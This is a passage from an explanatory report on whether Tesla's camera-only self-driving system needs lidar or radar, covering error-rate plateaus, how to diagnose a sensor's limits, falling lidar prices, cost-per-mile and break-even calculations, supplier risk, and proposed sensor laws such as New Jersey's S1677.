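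Older cars can also hold back the software for newer ones. Tesla began selling cars with Hardware 4 and sharper cameras in January 2023, but the first software for them shrank the images to match the resolution of the older cameras. Customers waited until December 2024 for a version that used the full resolution. Tesla probably did this to avoid maintaining two systems, and it would face the same choice if only some of its cars had lidar.

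Lidar would add little raw data. Tesla's eight cameras record about 1.4 billion pixels a second, and a lidar that returned 2 million points a second, with four numbers for each, would add less than 1% to that. But the neural network would need a separate part to process the lidar data, and Tesla would have to fit this on a chip that it already uses heavily.

Staff skills matter too, but there is little public evidence about them. Tesla's engineers have spent five years getting as much as possible out of video, and they would have to relearn how to calibrate and synchronize other sensors. The company could hire people with those skills if its leaders wanted to. The reported dispute over radar suggests that the engineers' views did not decide which sensors Tesla used.

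Tesla could still build a new robotaxi with lidar next year. Upgrading the millions of cars already on the road would be much harder, and putting lidar in the new car would draw attention to that problem.

### Missed forecasts and a working service

Being locked into cameras does Tesla no harm if cameras turn out to be good enough. Critics who say that Tesla is stuck usually also mean that its camera-based system has stopped improving or soon will. They usually cite Musk's forecasts as evidence.

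In October 2015, Elon Musk expected full autonomy in about three years. A year later, he expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019, he predicted more than a million robotaxis the following year. In July 2025, he predicted that Tesla's robotaxi service would reach about half of the US population by the end of that year, and in January 2026 he expected it to be in dozens of major cities by December. Tesla now operates driverless cars in eight metropolitan areas, and fewer than 2,000 of its cars have permission to run without a driver in Texas.

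These forecasts are good evidence that Musk's dates are unreliable, but not that progress has plateaued, because slow, steady progress would also miss optimistic deadlines.

The driverless service is better evidence. In January 2026 Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis, and by October the cars had covered more than 3 million miles with nobody on board. The service shows that cars relying on cameras can carry passengers without a driver. In 2021 Pollefeys said that seeking near-perfect driving simply by adding data was "doomed to fail". Tesla has since changed its network and computer as well as adding data, so its service doesn't directly refute him, but the company has gone further than he seems to have expected.

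However, a developer can also start a driverless service after its software has stopped improving, if it chooses easy enough roads and conditions. Tesla's expansion is therefore more informative than its launch. The service has grown from one city to eight areas, and its cars have run all night since November. Lambert reports that Ashok Elluswamy expects to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year". That would be a harder test, because those cars will have dirtier cameras and less frequent maintenance than a taxi fleet.

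### Telling a plateau from slow progress

To find out whether a system has reached a plateau, engineers can measure how its error rate changes as they add training data. In many machine-learning systems, the error rate E follows a curve of roughly this form:

E = F + A × N^(−b)

N is the amount of data, and A and b describe how fast the errors fall. F is the floor, the error rate that would remain with unlimited data. If F is zero, each tenfold increase in data cuts the errors by the same percentage. If F is above zero, the error rate levels off, which Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov expects to happen with cameras.

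In an invented example, one system's errors per million miles have no floor and fall by 40% with each tenfold increase in data. A second system has a floor of 20 errors per million miles, and each tenfold increase halves the errors above that floor.

| Training data | Slow progress | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 36 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 25 |

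The two systems have the same number of errors in each of the first two rows. In the third row they differ by 4 errors, but a count of 40 typically varies by about 6 through chance, so a million-mile test would not be enough to distinguish them. One system has about twice as many errors as the other only with 10,000 times the original data. Kilian Weinberger told IEEE Spectrum that the benefits of more data diminish "at some point", which is consistent with both columns.

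The test conditions also have to stay the same. Suppose a car makes 10 errors per million miles in cities and 2 on highways, and does 20% of its driving in cities, for an overall rate of 3.6. A new version halves both rates, so the company raises the share of city driving to 80%. The overall rate rises to 4.2 even though the software has improved. A company that keeps expanding into harder places can therefore seem to have reached a plateau while its software is still getting better, and moving to easier places can hide a real plateau.

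A flat curve may also mean only that the network is too small to learn more. Engineers should repeat the measurement with larger networks and more computing power. If the errors start to fall again, the limit was the network rather than the cameras.

Tesla does not appear to have published any such curve. The closest thing is its claim, reported in 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), that version 15 of Full Self-Driving handles critical safety scenarios 25 times better than the previous version. Tesla released version 15 in North America on 21 November 2026.

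If that means one twenty-fifth as many failures in the same scenarios with the same cameras, then better software would have prevented 96% of the previous version's failures, and missing information could have caused at most 4%. But Tesla has not explained how it chose the scenarios or what it counted. If few of them involved fog, glare or darkness, the result would be weak evidence about the limits of cameras.

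### Whether the sensor is to blame

Even when errors stop falling, another kind of sensor is only one possible remedy.

| What limits the system | How engineers could tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Errors fall when they add examples | More or better examples |
| Computer | A larger network, too slow for the car, does better on the same video | A faster computer |
| Camera | A sharper, cleaner or better-placed camera records what the old one missed | New cameras |
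| Visible light | No practical camera records the object, but lidar or radar does | Another modality |

Hardware 3 was limited mainly by its computer, but Tesla has also fixed problems with its cameras. In October 2025 it added a camera to the front bumper of its new cars to cover an area close to the car that the windscreen cameras can't see. In January 2026 it sealed the housing of the front cameras, because plastics in the dashboard were giving off chemicals that made the picture less clear. Tesla fixed both problems without adding lidar, though critics could have cited either as a weakness of cameras.

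Only the last row of the table describes a limit of vision itself. Suppose a camera records a faint grey patch 80 m ahead on a dark road. In 99 of 100 such cases the patch is a scrap of tyre, and in the other it is a person lying in the road, but the images are identical. With more training, the network can learn that the chance of a person is 1%, but it can't learn which patch is the person. The car has to slow down for all 100 patches or hit the person. Lidar could separate the two if their shapes differed enough. A sharper camera or brighter headlights might also do so, and engineers should test those before concluding that visible light is the limit.

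Tesla could do much of this sorting with recordings it already has. Engineers could run the video of each serious failure through a much larger network and show it to people who don't know what happened next. If either detects the hazard in time, the cameras recorded enough information, and if neither does, they probably didn't.

To find the remaining failures, Tesla would need to compare its cameras with another sensor, which it could do without changing its customers' cars. If 200 test cars with lidar and radar drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 7 million miles in a year, and engineers could count the hazards that only the extra sensors detected. That would be too few miles to measure the rarest failures, but enough to find out whether cameras regularly miss things at night or in bad weather.

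## What it costs to keep other sensors, and when it pays

A carmaker must choose its sensors years before it knows whether cameras alone will be good enough. If it leaves out lidar and cameras aren't good enough, it may face a refit like the one Tesla has offered some owners of its older cars. If it fits lidar and cameras turn out to be enough, it has wasted the price of a lidar on every car. That price has fallen a lot, so a choice that made sense in 2016 may not make sense now.

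### From $75,000 to $200

Velodyne's spinning lidar cost at least $75,000 in 2007, according to Miller. Boss, the car that won a US government race for driverless vehicles that year, carried more than $250,000 worth of sensors. By 2020, Velodyne's lidars for cars cost about $500, but only in large orders, and most buyers probably paid more. An executive at the Chinese carmaker BYD, cited in *比亚迪：千元级激光雷达具备普及条件，智驾标配时代要来了？* (江瀚视野, 2026), says lidar cost about 1,000 yuan ($150) in 2026, down from about $1,500 five years earlier.

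The accounts of two Chinese manufacturers, Hesai and RoboSense, are better evidence than an executive's round numbers. Dividing their product revenue by the number of lidars sold gives these average prices, in yuan:

| Period | Hesai | RoboSense |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2,209 | 2,702 |
| First half of 2026 | 1,399 | 1,332 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1,334 | At most 1,169 |

The half-year figures come from Hesai's and RoboSense's reports, both titled *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). For the third quarter, Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports $145.2 million from 729,673 lidars, or $199 each. RoboSense (2026) gives only its total revenue for that quarter. This total includes other products and services, so its average lidar price must be below 1,169 yuan.

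These averages make lidar for cars look somewhat cheaper than it is, because they include simpler units. EVMagz reports that blind-spot sensors and lidars for robotic lawn mowers made up about half of RoboSense's shipments in one quarter. A $200 lidar also usually faces forward, while the old $75,000 Velodyne scanned all the way round. A robotaxi needs several lidars, some with a longer range.

Much of the saving came from chips. Older lidars needed more parts for each extra line they scanned, so a sharper picture cost more. In newer designs, a single chip holds an array of detectors and does much of the processing. 金融界's *群智咨询：激光雷达从8万美元跌至200美元 中国厂商垄断全球95%市场* (2026) explains that cost therefore no longer depends on the number of lines. Factories have changed as well. RoboSense's newest line can build 500,000 lidars a year with six people at final assembly.

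Chinese carmakers now fit lidar to ordinary cars. They installed more than 1.3 million lidars in the first four months of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *LiDAR Growth Accelerates as Non-Automotive Markets Take Off* (2026). Li Auto offers up to four on its L6, which sells for about 250,000 yuan. At Hesai's average price per lidar, four would cost about 2% of the car's price.

Prices may not keep falling this fast. Hesai's lidar business made an operating profit of about $30 per unit in the third quarter, but RoboSense as a whole lost 160 million yuan in the first half of the year, or about 220 yuan for every lidar it sold. RoboSense says demand from the AI industry has made some of its components scarcer and more expensive.

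Radar became cheap much earlier. In the late 1990s it was an option on luxury cars, used to keep a set distance from the car in front. Engineers later replaced costly gallium arsenide chips with silicon ones that combine transmitters, receivers and processing. By 2017 Toyota was fitting a forward radar as standard on the Corolla in the United States. Radar makers rarely publish prices, but rough industry estimates are $50 to $100 for a conventional radar and a few hundred dollars for an imaging radar. A basic lidar therefore now costs about as much as a good radar.

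### Two cents a mile

If a robotaxi carries $5,000 of extra sensors and drives 250,000 miles in its lifetime, the sensors cost 2 cents a mile. Miller says the sensors and computers on a 2019 Waymo may have cost more than $100,000, or more than 40 cents a mile over the same distance. Tesla's equipment, at about $2,000, cost less than 1 cent a mile. Miller cites projections that a full set of sensors with several lidars will add only $2,000 to $3,000 to a car by 2030, or about 1 cent a mile.

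Andrej Karpathy objected that a sensor's price is the smaller part of its cost. Developers don't publish the other costs, but a hypothetical example shows which ones could matter.

| Extra cost | Assumption | Cents per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | $5,000 over 250,000 miles | 2.0 |
| Power for sensors and computing | 500 watts at an average of 20 mph, 15 cents per kWh | 0.4 |
| Cleaning | 5 more minutes a day at $30 an hour, 150 miles a day | 1.7 |
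| Repair and recalibration | $1,000 every 100,000 miles | 1.0 |
| Engineering | $200 million shared by 50,000 cars | 1.6 |

The total is just under 7 cents, and the sensors account for less than a third of it, so Karpathy is right about this example. The electricity is cheap, but the same 500 watts would shorten an electric car's range in city traffic by about 9%, so the car would spend more time charging and less time carrying passengers.

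The engineering cost per mile depends most on the size of the fleet. A cost of $200 million comes to 80 cents a mile when spread over 1,000 cars, and less than a tenth of a cent over a million cars. Small developers therefore have a much stronger financial reason than large ones to use fewer kinds of sensor. Most small developers still use several, probably because extra sensors help them get a car working sooner.

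Whether the extra sensors are worth 7 cents a mile depends on how safe the car would be without them. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million. According to IIHS figures, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so those crashes cost about 29 cents a mile. If camera-only cars were as dangerous as human drivers, extra sensors would pay for themselves by preventing a quarter of the deaths. If camera-only cars already prevented 80% of the deaths, the rest would cost about 6 cents a mile, and preventing all of them would be worth slightly less than the sensors cost. Fewer injuries and repairs would add to the benefit, as would avoiding the kind of crash that ended Cruise's driverless service, which cost the company far more than any official value of a life.

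### One buyer's bill

On a private car, one buyer pays the whole $5,000 for the sensors, and the car earns no fares. At 12,000 miles a year, she would need almost 21 years to drive 250,000 miles. Brad Templeton's rule is that each part adds two to five times its own cost to a car's list price, so $5,000 of sensors would add at least $10,000.

By the same rule, a single $200 lidar would add $400 to $1,000 to the price of a family car. That is a noticeable sum, but people pay as much for a better stereo. The buyer gets less from the lidar than a robotaxi company would, because she is watching the road and can catch many of the camera's mistakes. Whether she should pay for it depends partly on whether she expects the car to drive itself one day.

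### An extra sensor as insurance

A carmaker can treat a second kind of sensor as insurance against a plateau in cameras. Suppose the sensor costs c per car, the chance that cameras prove insufficient is p, and a later refit plus lost service would cost R. Fitting the sensor now pays if

c < p × R

With c = $500 and R = $4,000, the break-even chance is 12.5%. A carmaker should fit the sensor only if it thinks cameras are more likely than that to fall short.

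| Cost of the sensor, installed | Break-even chance if a refit costs $4,000 |
|---|---|
| $200 | 5% |
| $500 | 12.5% |
| $1,500 | 37.5% |
| $4,000 or more | Never pays |

At 2016 prices, the calculation in the table could not justify lidar on a mass-market car, even for someone who strongly doubted cameras. Tesla's decision to leave it out was therefore reasonable on cost alone. At today's lower prices, the same decision requires a good deal of confidence in cameras.

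A carmaker can also prepare a car for lidar without fitting it, by leaving space for the sensor, running the wiring and choosing a computer with a spare connection. Suppose this costs $50 and cuts the price of a later refit from $4,000 to $1,500. Preparing the car is then cheaper on average than doing nothing if p, the chance of needing the refit, is above 2%, and cheaper than fitting the sensor immediately if p is below 30%. For a carmaker that is unsure, it is probably the best choice over most of that range. However, the car collects no lidar data until the sensor is fitted.

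R is different for a robotaxi company. If a refit costs $10,000 and keeps the car off the road for 60 days at $200 a day, R is $22,000, and installing $5,000 of sensors from the start breaks even if the chance of needing the refit is 23%. But the company can also wait for its cars to wear out instead of refitting them. At 150 miles a day, a robotaxi reaches 250,000 miles in less than five years, and the company can put lidar in its replacement.

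Keeping other sensors as insurance is worth more than the formula implies, because if cameras prove insufficient, they do so in every car of the same design. A company with a million such cars is choosing between a certain cost of $500 million and a one-in-eight chance of losing $4 billion. The average loss is the same, but losing $4 billion could ruin a smaller company, which is a reason to pay somewhat more than the break-even price.

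### What the sum leaves out

The formula includes the cost of a refit but not the cost of crashes that happen before anyone decides on one. Suppose cameras turn out to be insufficient, and the extra sensor would have prevented one $1 million crash for every 1,000 cars. That adds $1,000 per car to the loss and lowers the break-even chance from 12.5% to 10%.

Such a benefit depends on the software using the sensor, so a carmaker that pays for the hardware but not for the engineers may get very little for its money. Volvo delivered its first EX90 electric cars in 2024 with a roof lidar that did not yet help the car to drive, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving did not use the new radar in the Model S and Model X. An unused sensor can still save the cost of a refit later, but only if it turns out to be the right model in the right place. If the chance of that is 50%, the break-even chance in the original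 example doubles to 25%.

Some cars also can't be refitted at a reasonable price. For these cars, R is what the maker owes an owner who never gets what she paid for. If the refund is $8,000, the low end of what some Tesla owners paid for the self-driving package, a $500 sensor breaks even at about 6%.

Finally, p is a guess. Tesla's engineers would probably put it near zero and Waymo's well above a half, and each could defend a figure that justifies its own design. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that a lidar that costs $200 or $500 can be worth fitting even if p is lower than Waymo's engineers would estimate.

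### Luminar and the risk of needing a supplier

Using lidar also makes carmakers dependent on the companies that supply it. Luminar, the American company that supplied the lidar car in Mark Rober's painted-wall video, went public in 2020 at a valuation of about $3.4 billion. It had agreements with Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and several other carmakers. Its lidar used 1,550-nanometre light, which needs detectors made from a more expensive material than silicon. In 2023 its sensors cost $500 to $1,000.

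The lidar maker Luminar expanded to meet large orders from Volvo, most of which never came. In 2025 Volvo decided to stop fitting Luminar's lidar as standard to the EX90 and ES90, and then ended the contract. Luminar filed for bankruptcy that December with debts of at least $500 million. MicroVision, another lidar company, bought Luminar's lidar business for $33 million in early 2026.

When a carmaker's lidar supplier fails, switching to another company's sensor can mean redesigning the mounting as well as adapting the software, because the new unit may have a different shape and field of view. Volvo, which had shaped the EX90's roof around Luminar's sensor, chose to go without lidar. It could do so because its cars still had cameras, radar and a driver. A robotaxi company whose software depended on the same sensor would have been in much more trouble.

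The suppliers also depend on carmakers. Hesai's finance chief told investors that several carmakers, including some Hesai customers, had cut their 2026 sales targets (刘, 2026, *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*). Hesai could absorb the cuts because it sells to many carmakers and to robot makers, whereas Luminar relied heavily on one carmaker.

Buying from the cheapest supplier also brings supply and security risks. 金融界 reports an estimate that Chinese companies hold 95% of the world lidar market, so a trade dispute could cut off most of the supply. Begeek's *Le lidar chinois s'impose dans l'automobile américaine, mais à quel prix ?* (2026) describes a US federal laboratory's work on whether Chinese lidars could be used to spy on drivers or disrupt their cars. The United States restricts some Chinese technology in cars but still largely allows lidar. If it banned Chinese lidars, American carmakers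 would have to pay much more or do without lidar.

Low lidar prices may also harm quality. In *出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年* (董, 2026), an industry official warns that companies under price pressure cut testing and quality control first. The article describes a recent recall in which a fault in a supplier's process may have damaged the power chips inside lidars, so that driver assistance could switch off or fail to start. A camera-only car can't have that fault, although camera chips fail too.

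A developer can avoid depending on a lidar supplier by making its own, as Waymo does, but it then has to pay for development. Mobileye tried this and gave up in 2024, partly because the prices of other companies' lidars had fallen faster than it expected. It lost the money it had spent, but it could still buy lidar from another company.

Detailed maps can restrict a developer in a similar way. Suppose mapping a city and keeping the map current costs $1 million a year. With 100 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, that is 20 cents a mile, ten times as much as the sensors in the earlier example. With 2,000 robotaxis, it is 1 cent. A company that relies on such maps therefore has good reason to put many cars in a few dense cities, and will find it expensive to serve small towns. If a rival could drive safely without maps, the company would have to rework software designed to depend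 on them.

### XPeng, Rivian and Volvo

Several carmakers have changed their minds about lidar, in both directions.

| Maker | Change | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| XPeng | Fitted two lidars to its P5 in 2021, left lidar out of the P7+ in 2024 | Better cameras, and an AI model trained mostly on video |
| Rivian | Announced in December 2025 that it would add one forward lidar to later versions of its R2 | Lower prices, and a second way to detect what cameras miss |
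| Volvo | Stopped fitting lidar as standard to the EX90 and ES90 | Luminar's failure to meet its contract, and supply risk |

XPeng's decision to drop lidar is the best evidence for Tesla's view, because XPeng had used lidar for several years and decided that its software did better without it. It had plenty of suppliers, since the world's largest lidar makers are in China. But XPeng kept radar, so its cars did not rely on cameras alone, and a driver still had to watch the road. Lidar also cost more in 2024, when XPeng dropped it, than it does now.

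Rivian made the opposite choice a year later, when a lidar cost a few hundred dollars. Its existing cars had cameras and radar. It added lidar and a more powerful computer together in a new model, so it didn't have to refit anything, although the first R2s had neither. A second sensing channel is more valuable to Rivian because it wants its cars to drive without supervision eventually.

Volvo's decision is weak evidence of whether lidar is useful, because the supplier was a large part of the problem. All three decisions fit the break-even calculation, in which a carmaker's choice depends on the price, what it expects cameras to achieve, and whether a driver is there to catch mistakes.

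### Rules that would require a second modality

A law could require carmakers to use sensors other than cameras, whatever their engineers think. New Jersey bill S1677 comes closest to doing so. It would require driverless cars to have "a camera system and two distinct sensing modalities" that can still detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors*. If it passed, Tesla's robotaxis could not operate in the state without new hardware. The bill covers only fully self-driving cars, so it would not affect Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

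InsideEVs points out that the bill names no particular hardware, but in practice it requires both lidar and radar. A car with cameras and a very good imaging radar would fail, even if it could drive using either one alone. The bill does at least require the other sensors to work when the cameras don't, so a developer could not comply by adding a radar whose readings the software discards whenever the cameras miss a car.

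An earlier version of the New Jersey bill stalled in the last legislative session over industry and safety concerns. Route Fifty's *Driverless cars get green light from NJ Senate panel* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, reintroduced it in January 2026 and shortened the planned testing programme from five years to three. The bill cleared a Senate committee in May. In July, OECD's *New Jersey Bill Threatens Tesla Robotaxi Deployment Over Sensor Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that it was still advancing and that a similar bill was pending in New York. Neither bill appears to have become law.

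Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, supports the requirement. He told The Verge that a car needs lidar to run around the clock on most New Jersey roads, and that "camera-only technology is not up to the challenge". Tesla has since begun running its robotaxis all night in Texas and Florida, which answers part of his objection, but those states get much less snow than New Jersey. On its campaign page, *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, Tesla argues that the bill offers no route to a commercial service and would deny residents cheaper travel and more independence.

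The case for such a rule is that camera-only cars haven't yet driven enough miles without a driver to show how often they have fatal crashes. The case against it is that a legislature would be choosing parts instead of setting a safety standard. A camera-only car proven safer than its rivals would still be illegal, while a badly designed car with all three sensors could meet the rule.

In Europe, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping sets how far a car must be able to detect other vehicles and requires it to respond when bad weather shortens that distance. It doesn't require particular sensors, so a carmaker could leave out lidar if it convinced the approval authority that cameras alone met those requirements.

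China's first mandatory safety standard for cars that drive themselves under some conditions takes effect in 2027, according to Longport's *HSAI (Trans)*, an investors' summary of Hesai's results. The summary lists the standard among developments that could help Hesai, but does not say that the standard requires lidar. A standard can favour lidar without naming it, for example by testing whether a car travelling fast at night stops for a dark object.

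Even a bill that may never become law changes the break-even calculation. Suppose a carmaker estimates a 5% chance that cameras prove technically insufficient and an independent 10% chance that an important market requires another sensor. The chance of needing a refit for at least one of these reasons is 14.5%. That is enough to justify the $500 sensor in the original example, although neither risk would be enough alone.
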